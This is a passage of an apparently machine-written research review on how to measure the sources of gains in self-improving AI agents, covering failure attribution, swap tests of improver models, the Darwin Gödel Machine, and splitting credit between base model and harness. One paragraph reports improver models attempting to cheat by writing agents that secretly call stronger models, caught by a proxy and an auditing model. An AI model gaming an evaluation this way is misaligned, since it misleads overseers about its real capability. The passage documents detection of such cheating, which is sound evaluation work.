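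Other researchers measure diagnosis separately from any later improvement, in a task called failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task for a failed transcript in which an annotator has marked the earliest step whose error ultimately caused the failure. The diagnoser predicts which step that was, and step accuracy is the probability that it is correct. Agent accuracy is a looser measure, for systems with several agents, of whether the diagnoser blamed the right one.

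Models are much better at identifying which agent caused a failure than at identifying the step where it went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), models that read the whole log at once named the right agent in a little over half of cases. Reading the log one step at a time made them worse at naming the agent but better at locating the mistake. The DGM gives o1 the whole log at once. This may suit o1's job of choosing a feature, which depends more on knowing which component is weak than on finding the exact mistake.

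Plain prompting can do very badly on long transcripts. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), GPT-4o found the right step in 2.8% of cases and the newer GPT-5.1 in 3.6%. AgentScope, which first structures the transcript, raised this to 28–31%. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a best step accuracy of 50.0% on different data. In that paper, filtering the log before diagnosis raised GPT-5's step accuracy by 13.6 points.

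The way people prepare the log can therefore matter more than the choice of model. If researchers running a swap test replace o1 and also change how they present the logs, they could credit the new model with an improvement that came from the formatting.

*Diagnosing with Insights* also tested whether privileged information helps by showing the diagnosing model the solution. Accuracy at finding the faulty step fell slightly, from 2.8% to 2.1% for GPT-4o and from 3.6% to 2.0% for GPT-5.1. This is weak evidence that o1 did not gain much from the hidden tests, because the scores were so low that the models may have been unable to use any extra information, and because finding a faulty step is a different task from proposing a new tool.

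An auditor can also check individual diagnoses before a full run. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes DoVer, a method that changes the intermediate state identified as the cause of a failure and checks whether the failure goes away. The auditor could do this for a sample of diagnoses from o1 and Claude. Coding agents' failures are difficult to diagnose because their transcripts contain so much irrelevant code, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), which describes RootSE, the first benchmark for diagnosing these failures.

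### What happens when researchers change the diagnosing model

The most direct evidence comes from prompt optimization, where the harness is little more than a set of prompts and the diagnosing model is easy to replace. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely applicable version in which a "reflection" model reads the current prompt, a transcript, the score and written feedback, then writes a new prompt. The feedback may include compiler errors, failed rubric items or human graders' explanations, so it can contain privileged information too.

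In one example, the seed prompt is a single line asking for a search query. The optimized prompt is about a page long and explains how to find what the first search missed. For instance, if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the next query should target the region. Writing that revision depended mostly on noticing what the searches kept missing. But the reflection model both diagnoses the problem and writes the new prompt, so replacing it tests both jobs together.

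*Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) runs GEPA with different pairs of executor and reflection models and compares each pair's optimized prompt with the base prompt. Comparing pairs that share an executor shows what each reflection model adds. The reflection model is never shown the validation examples used to select prompts. The DGM could take the same precaution by diagnosing failures on one set of tasks and selecting agents on another.

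A stronger reflection model doesn't always produce a better final result. *P^2O* (2026) combines GEPA with training of the executor's weights. In one version, the executor's model, Qwen3-4B, reflected on its own failures. In the other, the much stronger Kimi-K2 reflected on them. After the first round, Kimi-K2's prompts scored higher than Qwen3-4B's on the same set of hard problems with the same executor weights. Yet the model trained with Kimi-K2's prompts finished at 57.9%, 6.3 points below the model trained with its own prompts.

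The paper's explanation is that a prompt helps training only if the model can learn the behavior the prompt brings out. This reversal might not occur in the DGM, where the weights stay fixed and the agent can use a helpful tool for as long as it keeps it. But a change that raises the score immediately could make later improvements harder to find, so an experimenter comparing o1 with Claude should let both runs finish before judging which model diagnosed better.

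## Testing whether a stronger model wrote the improvements

Even when an agent diagnoses its own failures, its gains can still come from another model that writes the new code. For example, *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS; Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) used GPT-4 to design agents for 25 rounds but ran those agents on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model, to save money.

The experiment used small puzzles from ARC, in which the solver sees a few example grids, works out the rule that transforms them and applies it to a new grid. GPT-4 started with an archive of five agents that people had designed. In each round it read the archive, described an idea for a new agent, wrote it as a Python function and checked twice that it was new. The search program then ran the agent on twenty puzzles and added its code and score to the archive.

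The resulting agents beat the hand-designed ones on sixty other puzzles. The best one refines its answers using several kinds of feedback, including comments from simulated experts on traits such as efficiency and simplicity. Researchers had already published similar techniques, some of which were in the starting archive, and GPT-4 probably knew others from its training. Hu and colleagues say one advantage of writing agents in code is that the search can draw on models' existing expertise. Some of GPT-3.5's improvement could therefore come from knowledge that GPT-4 wrote into the agents' code.

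Hu and colleagues point out that the winning design developed gradually. Varied feedback appeared in round 5, expert evaluators in round 11 and simulated human feedback in round 12, and the best agent combined all three. The search may have learned from earlier rounds, but GPT-4 might also have produced much the same sequence by trying one familiar technique after another.

An earlier experiment suggested that the improver's strength could decide whether a loop works at all. Eric Zelikman and colleagues' Self-Taught Optimizer (2023) is a short program that uses a language model to improve other programs, and they ran it on its own source code. With GPT-4, the program got better on average at improving other programs, but with GPT-3.5 it got worse. However, the same model wrote the new versions and handled the calls those versions made, so switching models changed both the improver and the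 executor.

### Changing only the improver

A cleaner test changes only the model that writes the improvements. For ADAS, GPT-3.5 would design the agents instead of GPT-4, and the agents would still run on GPT-3.5. Suppose the best starting agent solves 10% of the puzzles, GPT-3.5's best design solves 14% and GPT-4's best design solves 18%. Then half of GPT-4's eight-point gain required the stronger designer.

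Lin and colleagues' notation makes this precise. Let J(f, H) be the score of base model f in harness H, and let H_T be the harness after T rounds of edits by improver e. The gain for that pair is

Δ(f, e) = J(f, H_T) − J(f, H₀).

Δ(f, s) is the gain when the stronger model s writes the edits for an executor running on model f, and Δ(f, f) is the gain when f writes them itself. The stronger model's contribution is the difference, Δ(f, s) − Δ(f, f). If this difference is near zero, the executor would have gained about as much without the stronger model.

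Everything else should stay the same, including the evidence the improver reads and the files it may edit. The budget is harder to match. With equal numbers of rounds, the weaker model gets as many tries as the stronger one, but with equal spending it may get many more, and more tries give it a better chance of producing a version worth keeping. An experimenter should decide in advance whether to match rounds or spending. The prompt can also favor one model if people wrote it while watching that model work. *Evo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models improve harnesses, has public code and data that an experimenter could start from.

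### Seven improvers and three executors

Lin and colleagues ran this comparison in May 2026 with seven improvers, from the small open model Qwen3.5-9B to Claude Opus 4.6. Each improver edited harnesses for three executors (Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B). The researchers used three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified; MCP-Atlas, which has 500 requests that an agent must answer by combining calls to real software tools; and SkillsBench, which has 86 tasks from fields such as data analysis and audio.

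All improvers received the same instructions and budget. Lin and colleagues define an improver's updating gain as its average over the three executors:

Δ_update(e) = [Δ(f₁, e) + Δ(f₂, e) + Δ(f₃, e)] / 3.

The results, in percentage points, were:

| Improver | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
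| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The best and worst improvers never differ by more than 3.1 points, and a different model leads on each benchmark. Qwen3-32B solves 3.6% of SWE-bench Verified itself, but its edits help the executors slightly more than those of Opus 4.6, which solves 74.2%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the ability to write useful updates is "flat" across models of different strength, and they advise developers to spend their money on the executor.

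Luck could explain much of the remaining spread. Suppose repeating a run changes the outcome of one task in five. An improver's average over 1,500 SWE-bench attempts would then have a standard deviation of √(0.1/1500), or 0.8 points, and the best and worst of seven equally good improvers would differ by about 2.2 points on average, close to the actual SWE-bench difference of 2.3 points.

The small model's win on SkillsBench is even less secure. Across the three executors, its edits raised the number of solved tasks by ten out of 258, and Opus 4.6's edits raised it by six. Lin and colleagues describe the scores as averages over five trials, but each score matches a whole number of tasks out of 86. That is unlikely for five-trial averages, so the scores may come from single attempts.

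One example suggests how a small model can write improvements as useful as a stronger model's. In a SkillsBench task about counting events in a data stream, Opus 4.6 didn't filter for "FINISH" events and scored 0.67. With a skill written by either Qwen3.5-9B or Opus 4.6, it scored 1.0, and both skills contained the same five steps. The steps are so specific to this task that the skills presumably came from an earlier attempt at it. The models that wrote the skills also received the grader's feedback, and writing down a correction that the feedback points to is much easier than inventing a new method.

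### Each model's own edits against those of Opus 4.6

The averages don't directly answer the question about a stronger helper, but the appendix lists every pairing. Two of the three executors have a stronger model among the improvers, so the comparison can be made for them:

| Executor | Benchmark | Starting harness | Own edits | Edits by Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | SWE-bench Verified | 20.7% | 40.0% | 38.0% |
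| Qwen3-235B | MCP-Atlas | 25.0% | 24.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | SkillsBench | 4.7% | 5.8% | 3.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | SWE-bench Verified | 73.2% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | MCP-Atlas | 54.0% | 57.0% | 57.2% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | SkillsBench | 24.4% | 25.6% | 27.9% |

Opus 4.6's edits did better in four of the six rows and averaged 0.6 points higher across all six. The most impressive result for self-improvement is in the first row, where Qwen3-235B almost doubled its score with its own edits and gained nothing extra from a far stronger improver. Qwen3-235B also accounts for most of the SWE-bench gains in the previous table. When Opus 4.6 wrote the edits, for example, Qwen3-235B gained 17.3 points and each Claude model gained less than 3, for an average of 7.4.

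On MCP-Atlas, the same model's edits didn't help, while Opus 4.6's added 4.3 points. A single difference of this size could be luck, but Lin and colleagues also tested both improvers with three further executors, and Opus 4.6's edits were better for all six, by between 1.4 and 5.9 points. Two equally good improvers would produce such a one-sided result only about 3% of the time. Still, searching a large table will turn up some such pattern, so the test should be repeated before anyone relies on the result. On SWE-bench, Qwen3-235B's edits did as well as or better than Opus 4.6's for all six executors.

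What the improvers were allowed to edit may explain the difference between the two benchmarks. On SWE-bench and SkillsBench, they could only write skills. On MCP-Atlas, they could also rewrite the main prompt and add to the agent's memory, so a stronger model had more room to use its judgment. They couldn't change tools or control code on any of the three, so the study provides little evidence about loops like the DGM and ADAS, in which the improver writes code.

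The scoring also makes improvers look more alike than they are. The formula for Δ(f, e) uses the final harness, but Lin and colleagues scored each task with the harness the agent had when it reached that task. This prevents a task's own feedback from raising its score, but it also averages the late harness's scores with those of early harnesses that the improver had barely changed. If an improver's edits raised the pass rate steadily from 0 to 6 points above the baseline, the study would report a gain of 3. Running every finished harness on fresh tasks would avoid this averaging.

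### Executors that can't use the edits

A swap test can also fail because the executor doesn't use what the improver wrote. Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in only 25% of its SkillsBench attempts, compared with about 96% for Opus 4.6. In one case it picked the right skill but put the request to load it inside a longer message, which the software rejected. When it did load a skill, a judging model found that it followed the instructions 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus 4.6. With such an executor, excellent and useless edits would produce nearly the same score.

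To compare executors, Lin and colleagues define harness benefit as the largest gain that any of three improvers (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B) produces for a given model:

Δ_benefit(f) = max over e of Δ(f, e).

On SWE-bench this was 4.4 points for Qwen3-32B, 19.3 for Qwen3-235B and 2.6 for Opus 4.6. The weakest model couldn't use the edits well, and the strongest may have had fewer failures left that an edit could fix.

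Reporting the maximum of three runs makes small benefits look more certain than they are, because it picks the luckiest run. Haiku 4.5's benefit on SWE-bench is 2.4 points, but its three gains were −1.0, +2.4 and −0.6, which average 0.3. Qwen3-235B's benefit of 19.3 points doesn't have this problem, since all three improvers raised its score by at least 17 points.

An experimenter should therefore choose an executor that reads and follows its harness but still fails often enough to leave room for improvement. Qwen3-235B fits only partly, because it loaded skills as often as Opus 4.6 but followed them in 35% of cases.

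### Models that edit their own harness

In *Self-Harness*, Zhang and colleagues use no stronger model. Each of three models edits its own harness, which starts out small. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, all three scored higher on held-out tasks, whose transcripts the model never saw when editing its harness. MiniMax M2.5 went from 40.5% to 61.9%, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 23.8% to 38.1%, and GLM-5 from 42.9% to 57.1%.

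These percentages are consistent with 21 held-out tasks attempted twice each, so MiniMax M2.5's 21.4-point gain is nine more successes in 42 attempts. Results on the same tasks also influenced which edits were kept, so the final scores may be somewhat inflated.

The gains on AppWorld, in which an agent works with simulated apps, are too large to dismiss this way. GLM-5 rose from 41.1% to 77.8% on ninety held-out tasks. Its final harness adds two rules, to read every page of results before changing anything and to distinguish requests for action, which need no written answer, from requests for information. In one payment task, the original agent looked only at the first page of transactions and then gave an unnecessary answer. The agent with the final harness found and updated all twelve records.

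GLM-5 didn't need a stronger model to write those rules, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether a stronger model would have written better ones. MiniMax M2.5 gained much less on AppWorld, going from 45.6% to 55.0% on the held-out tasks. The description of its accepted edits mentions reading every page but no rule about when to give a written answer. If MiniMax M2.5 missed that rule, letting GLM-5 edit its harness might close part of the gap. This swap test would be easy to run, since the software for both models already exists.

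On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B raised its held-out score from 18.2% to 39.4%, while GLM-5 went from 48.5% to 50.0%, or one more success in 66 attempts. So even with the same method, how much a model can help itself varies a lot with the benchmark and with how much was missing from its starting harness.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a stronger external agent improving a weaker one. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, its harness for Haiku 4.5 scored 37.6%, which was 2.1 points above the best result previously reported for that model. Comparing this with the Self-Harness results couldn't show which kind of improver was better, because the executors, starting harnesses and task selections all differ.

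### Building a whole agent

The best evidence that a strong improver matters comes from the harder job of programming an agent. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the improver receives a description of the required interface, a set of practice tasks and a way to score its attempts. It has 12 or 24 hours to write the agent, which Lu and colleagues then test on hidden tasks. The executor's model is fixed as Qwen3-8B for mathematics, science questions and competitive programming, and as Haiku 4.5 for SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench.

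The table gives average scores over three runs for most of the improvers they tested:

| Improver | Math (AIME) | Science | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 60.9% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.4% | 57.2% | 55.7% | 44.3% | 26.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.3% | 38.3% | 44.6% | 37.3% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7% | 54.1% | 30.0% | 39.3% | 23.2% |
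| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7% | 29.6% | 26.6% | 29.3% | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | not tested | not tested | not tested | 32.3% | 34.5% |
| GLM-5 (5.1 in the last two columns) | 35.5% | 54.2% | 23.1% | 47.6% | 25.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 (M2.7 in the last two columns) | 30.6% | 36.3% | 26.0% | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| Best baseline written by people | 73.3% | 59.7% | 55.5% | 63.7% | 32.6% |

The choice of improver changes the score by more than 50 points on AIME and 60 on SWE-bench. In Lin and colleagues' averages, it changes the score by at most 3.1 points. Only 5 of the 39 combinations of improver and benchmark beat the human baseline. The improver was a Claude model in four of them and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the fifth, which was on Terminal-Bench.

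Most of this spread comes from bad agents rather than very good ones. In the three reasoning columns, the baseline is Qwen3-8B with a standard prompt. MiniMax M2.5 had hours to improve on that and produced agents that scored less than half the baseline in mathematics and programming. Some agents lost all their work because they didn't save partial answers before their time ran out. The best result in mathematics was only 5 points above the baseline.

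This helps reconcile the two studies. Lin and colleagues' improvers added notes to an agent that already worked, so a poor edit could do only limited damage, whereas Lu and colleagues' improvers could break the whole agent. MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-5 improved their own agents in Self-Harness, where edits were small and an acceptance test rejected harmful ones, but they struggled when they had to write an entire program for Qwen3-8B. Small edits and an acceptance test can apparently make up for some of an improver's weakness.

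The ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the improvers' models, because the models ran in different harnesses. The Claude and open-weight models used Claude Code, the GPT models used Codex, and Gemini used its own command-line tool. GPT-5.3-Codex's poor results could therefore be partly due to its harness.

Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are the fairest pair to compare because both ran in Claude Code. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 4.7's agents scored 13.1 points higher, with a standard error of about 3 points based on three runs each. On SWE-bench they scored 16.6 points higher, but the standard error is about 12 points because one of Opus 4.6's runs scored 21.6% and another 60.0%. The Terminal-Bench result is good evidence that a better improver can add a lot when it writes all the code. The comparison also includes a newer model than any in Lin and colleagues' study.

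Those uneven runs are typical. A third of the combinations had a standard deviation above 10 points, so someone who ran each improver only once could easily rank two of them in the wrong order.

The designs that worked were fairly simple. The best reasoning agents asked Qwen3-8B the same question several times with varied prompts and took a majority vote, often running code to help. The best coding agents used a short loop with a few tools and a reminder to check every requirement before finishing. Experienced engineers would recognize these techniques, which again suggests that a strong improver does better partly because it knows what usually works and implements it without mistakes.

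An improver could also ruin a swap test by writing an agent that secretly calls a stronger model. Lu and colleagues send every permitted call through a proxy and have another model inspect the code for hidden calls. This auditing model flagged five runs for various kinds of attempted cheating, but none of the attempts raised a run's test score.

### Whether the improver learns anything during the run

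If GPT-4 could already produce good agent designs before the ADAS search began, the search rounds may have added little. Asking it for 25 designs separately and keeping the best could work just as well. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) reports a comparison of this kind on four question-answering benchmarks covering reading, mathematics, general knowledge and science.

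El and colleagues varied only which earlier agents they showed the improver. In the cumulative version, which follows ADAS, it received all of them. In the parallel version, it received only the seven starting agents and their scores, so no design could build on another from the same run. In the evolutionary version, it received the seven best agents so far. After each search, they tested the agent with the best training score on new questions.

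The best starting agent averaged 49.0% on those questions. The cumulative search reached 52.2%, the evolutionary search 55.2% and the parallel search 55.9%. So the improver gained 6.9 points over the best starting agent without learning from any of its own earlier designs, and it gained less when it could see all of them.

Most of the cumulative version's shortfall comes from the mathematics benchmark, where it scored 41.2% and the parallel version scored 51.8%. On the other three benchmarks, the gap was less than 2 points. These are averages of only three runs, too few to conclude that a long history generally harms an improver. The evolutionary version produced better agents on average during training, as El and colleagues emphasize, but its best agent was only 0.3 points ahead of the parallel version's in training and 0.7 points behind on new questions.

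This makes it less convincing that the ideas in ADAS build on one another. A search can produce increasingly elaborate agents even when building on earlier ones isn't what raises the score. The 6.9 points could come from the improver's existing knowledge, the seven starting agents that people supplied, and picking the best of many tries. El and colleagues didn't vary the improver's strength, so their result can't show how much of that knowledge a weaker model would also have had.

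With the cost of the search included, the designed agents became cheaper per correct answer than the starting agents only after about 15,000 questions on two of the benchmarks, and never on the other two.

Iteration may matter more for agents that do long tasks. An improver learns little from a science quiz score beyond whether a design worked, but a transcript can reveal a fault that nobody would guess in advance. An experimenter could check this in Self-Harness by hiding the failures from each model. GLM-5 might well still propose reading every page of results, since that is ordinary programming advice. But MiniMax M2.5 also added a warning to label images "image_url" instead of "image" in tool messages, which it probably wouldn't have thought of without seeing the error.

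## Separating a new base model from a better harness

Swap tests of the diagnoser and the improver keep the executor's base model the same, but real projects often change it. A team may work on an agent for months, and they will usually switch to a better model when one comes out. If they report the first score with the old model and the last score with the new one, the difference combines the gain from the new model with the gain from the better harness, and you can't tell from those two scores how large either gain is.

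Comparisons between papers can also confuse a new base model with a better harness. The related-work section of *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites the DGM's 50.0% on SWE-bench near a score of 78.3% from later work by Liu and colleagues. The DGM used Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), while Liu and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and a set of only sixty tasks. The 28-point difference doesn't measure progress in self-improvement methods alone, because it also reflects what the newer model can do by itself.

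A single score on a new model has a similar problem. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the agent found by the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the DGM, scored 57.0% on SWE-bench Lite with GPT-5. That is good evidence that the harness works with GPT-5. To know how much the harness adds, we would also need GPT-5's score in the seed harness.

The opposite mistake is to attribute a gain from a new harness to a better model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Researchers present differences of 2 to 4 points as meaningful model advances, according to the same paper. When the research organization Epoch AI upgraded its version of SWE-bench Verified and re-evaluated key models, scores rose significantly, according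 to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The default leaderboard on the SWE-bench website avoids the problem by running every model in the same small harness, mini-SWE-agent.

### The two-by-two table

The remedy is to run both models in both harnesses, which gives four scores:

| | Seed harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | a | b |
| New model | c | d |

A before-and-after report contains only a and d. If we also have b and c, we can measure the harness effect with the old model (b − a) and with the new one (d − c). We can also measure the model effect in the seed harness (c − a) and in the evolved harness (d − b).

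If the harness adds the same amount to both models, the two effects simply add up to the total, d − a. Usually it doesn't, and the difference is called the interaction:

I = (d − c) − (b − a) = (d − b) − (c − a).

The interaction is positive if the new model gains more from the evolved harness than the old model did, and negative if it gains less. It is often negative because a better model and a better harness fix some of the same failures.

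The interaction makes the credit depend on the order of the changes. If we change the harness first, it gets b − a and the model gets d − b. If we change the model first, it gets c − a and the harness gets d − c. The usual solution is to average over both orders:

harness = ½[(b − a) + (d − c)]

model = ½[(c − a) + (d − b)]

These two numbers add up to d − a because each includes half of the interaction. Game theorists call each one a Shapley value. Splitting the interaction equally is a convention, and the averages can hide how much a harness's effect depends on the model. A harness that adds 20 points to one model and nothing to another gets the same average as one that adds 10 to each, so a report should always print the four scores next to the averages.

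With more than two models or harnesses, researchers can use the model in *MedicalHarness* (2026), which splits each score into an overall mean, a model effect, a harness effect, an interaction and the variation between repeated runs:

y = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + ε.

The paper's "harness share" attributes the whole interaction to the harness. That is reasonable for someone asking whether the choice of harness matters at all, but it gives the harness more credit than the average over both orders would.

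All four runs need the same tasks, time limits and reasoning settings, with no further search. The two missing runs would add roughly a tenth to the $22,000 that the DGM run cost. Zhang and colleagues estimate $350 for sixty SWE-bench tasks with Claude, which implies about $1,200 for each run of 200 tasks. It's best to do both runs promptly, because providers retire old models and nobody can fill in the top row afterwards.

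If the base model changes halfway through a run, the improver may also start using the new model. Suppose the bug-fixing agent from the first section moves to a newer model after round five. The newer model then writes the edits in rounds six to ten, but they appear in the table as harness improvements. Measuring how much those edits depended on the newer model requires a swap test of the improver as well.

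### The Darwin Gödel Machine with other models on SWE-bench

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM's seed agent and its best SWE-bench agent with two models that had played no part in the benchmark runs during that search:

| Executor's model | Seed harness | Evolved harness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
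| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |

Comparing only the old model with the seed harness and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the evolved one gives a combined gain of 39.5 points. Averaged over both orders of making the two changes, the harness accounts for ½(30.0 + 40.5) = 35.25 points and the model for ½(−1.0 + 9.5) = 4.25. The interaction is 40.5 − 30.0 = +10.5 points.

The harness accounts for almost all of this gain. The newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did better than its predecessor in the improved harness but not in the seed harness. One plausible reason is that the seed agent's editor could only overwrite whole files, which makes it hard for any model to apply a good fix to a long file.

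The order of the three models also reverses. In the seed harness, o3-mini comes first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet last, although the differences are small enough to be luck. In the evolved harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 26.5 points ahead of o3-mini. Running every model in one harness, as the SWE-bench leaderboard does, therefore shows which model is best in that harness, but a different model might be best in another.

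*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares three coding harnesses and finds that a harness that helps one model can hurt another. For example, mini-SWE-agent doesn't shorten its history, so a long attempt can overflow the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. This ended 11 of one Qwen model's 45 attempts at a set of hard tasks, while the two harnesses that compress the history lost at most one. A model that works in fewer steps might never run into this problem.

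The four scores in the SWE-bench calculation may not all come from the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran the transfer tests on 200 tasks. The evolved agent's 50.0% presumably comes from the same 200, because the DGM's best agents were tested on the larger set. The seed agent scored far too low to qualify for that set, so its 20.0% may come from only the first 60 tasks, though Zhang and colleagues don't specify. The two sets differ considerably in makeup, since Sphinx supplies 25 of the first 60 tasks but none of the other 140, which come from Django and Astropy.

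This uncertainty doesn't change the conclusion much. If the seed agent's true score on all 200 tasks were 15%, the harness would be credited with 37.75 points and the model with 6.75, and the interaction would be +5.5. If it were 25%, the harness would be credited with 32.75 points and the model with 1.75, and the interaction would be +15.5. Zhang and colleagues' public repository includes the seed agent's SWE-bench logs, so an auditor could settle the question by counting the tasks in them.

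The DGM selected its best agent partly for its score with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), so the 50.0% in the table probably includes some luck. The 59.5% should include less, because it was measured afresh with a different model. Correcting for this selection effect would make the interaction larger. If repeating a run changes the outcome of one task in five, the interaction has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, so the +10.5 is likely to be real, but its size is uncertain.

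### Whether the DGM's improvements are general

On Polyglot, the DGM evolved its harness with o3-mini as the executor's model. Zhang and colleagues then tried the seed and evolved harnesses with the two Claude models. All of these scores are for the full benchmark:

| Executor's model | Seed harness | Evolved harness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, used in the search | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
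| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |

Using the rise from 14.0% to 38.0% on the fifty search tasks in this table would mix those scores with full-benchmark ones and overstate the harness's effect on o3-mini's score by more than 7 points.

Going from o3-mini in the seed harness to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the evolved harness adds 22.6 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet isn't a newer version of o3-mini, so the table compares a weaker model with a stronger one. Averaging the effect of each change over both settings of the other attributes ½(16.5 + 1.2) = 8.85 points to the harness and ½(21.4 + 6.1) = 13.75 to the model. The interaction is 1.2 − 16.5 = −15.3, meaning the evolved harness adds 15.3 fewer points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with o3-mini. Switching to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and keeping the seed harness would have added 21.4 points, more than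 all 80 iterations of the search.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the results on both benchmarks that the DGM's improvements carry over to models other than the one used in the search. This is well supported for the SWE-bench harness, which solved about 80 more tasks out of 200 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20 more with o3-mini, although the gain with o3-mini was only a third of the gain with the model used in the search.

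By contrast, the Polyglot harness's gains of 1.2 and 1.3 points are only about three exercises each, because the benchmark has 225 exercises. If one exercise in five changes outcome when a run is repeated, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 3.0 points. The results are therefore compatible with a small benefit, no benefit or a small loss. The Claude models had room to improve, as both still failed about two thirds of the exercises.

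The best agent from the SWE-bench run, whose harness had developed around Claude, also raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%. The starting score is o3-mini's, so o3-mini presumably produced the second one too. If so, a harness evolved with a different model on different tasks helped o3-mini almost as much as the one evolved for it. It therefore seems more likely that o3-mini lacked something basic, which either harness supplied and the Claude models could manage without, than that the Polyglot harness is full of fixes for o3-mini's own quirks.

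Moving the Polyglot harness to SWE-bench helped much less, raising the score from 20.0% to 24.5%. Together, these results suggest that the SWE-bench run produced a broadly useful harness, while the Polyglot run produced one that mostly helped o3-mini on Polyglot. The claim of generality therefore has little support for the Polyglot run.

As with the bug-fixing agent, none of these results shows who produced the harness. OpenHands, a human-written open-source coding agent, scored 51.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks. If we put OpenHands in the table's evolved column, its harness accounts for a gain of 31.0 points over the DGM's seed agent, slightly more than the DGM's own harness does. Transfer does help rule out the possibility that the search merely fitted the harness to one model's quirks.

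### SelfSearch's transfer in both directions

Most transfer tests take one harness and try it on other models. *SelfSearch* is more informative because two model families each produce harnesses and also run each other's. In the GPT runs, GPT-5.6 Sol edits the agent and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna attempts the benchmark tasks. In the DeepSeek runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro edits and V4 Flash attempts the tasks. Each search follows two lineages, one instructed to add missing capabilities and the other to get better at changing approach when something fails.

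These are the results on 120 SWE-bench Verified tasks:

| Executor's model | Initial agent | Sol, capability | Sol, adaptive | V4 Pro, capability | V4 Pro, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.0% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 79.2% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.7% | 83.3% | 85.0% | 86.7% | 86.7% |

All four transfers between families scored higher than the initial agent, but the gains were small: two and four tasks for V4 Flash, and five and two for Luna. One outcome in five changes between runs, so the difference between two runs on 120 tasks has a standard deviation of about five tasks, and none of these results is convincing alone. Four positive results together are somewhat more convincing, but they are not fully independent, because each pair shares a starting score and the two lineages in each search read each other's records.

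V4 Pro's harnesses worked better than Sol's for both V4 Flash and Luna, even though Luna belongs to Sol's family. Luna solved an average of 93.5 tasks with V4 Pro's harnesses and 91.5 with Sol's. The differences for Luna are too small to prove anything, but these results show no sign that each family's harnesses suit its own models best.

The two searches used different prompts, so we can't conclude from their results that V4 Pro is the better improver. V4 Pro was asked to raise the agent's expected ability to solve tasks, while Sol was asked to raise the agent's ability to improve agents. V4 Pro also received a page of design guidance that Sol did not, including advice to prefer tools that the model can call reliably. The researchers had refined these texts over pilot searches, so some of V4 Pro's advantage may come from the texts.

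SelfSearch's harnesses had a good chance of transferring because the search never used benchmark tasks or scores, so it couldn't fit the harnesses to them. The editing model also differs from the executor's model in every run, so even results within a model family involve a change of model. The agents mostly added general tools, such as ones for viewing part of a file, replacing an exact piece of text, and searching with a limit on the output. The DGM had also come up with the first two. One of the GPT agents' more specialized additions, a tool for reading records of earlier editing sessions, was never used on the benchmarks.

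### VeRO's evidence of fragile transfer

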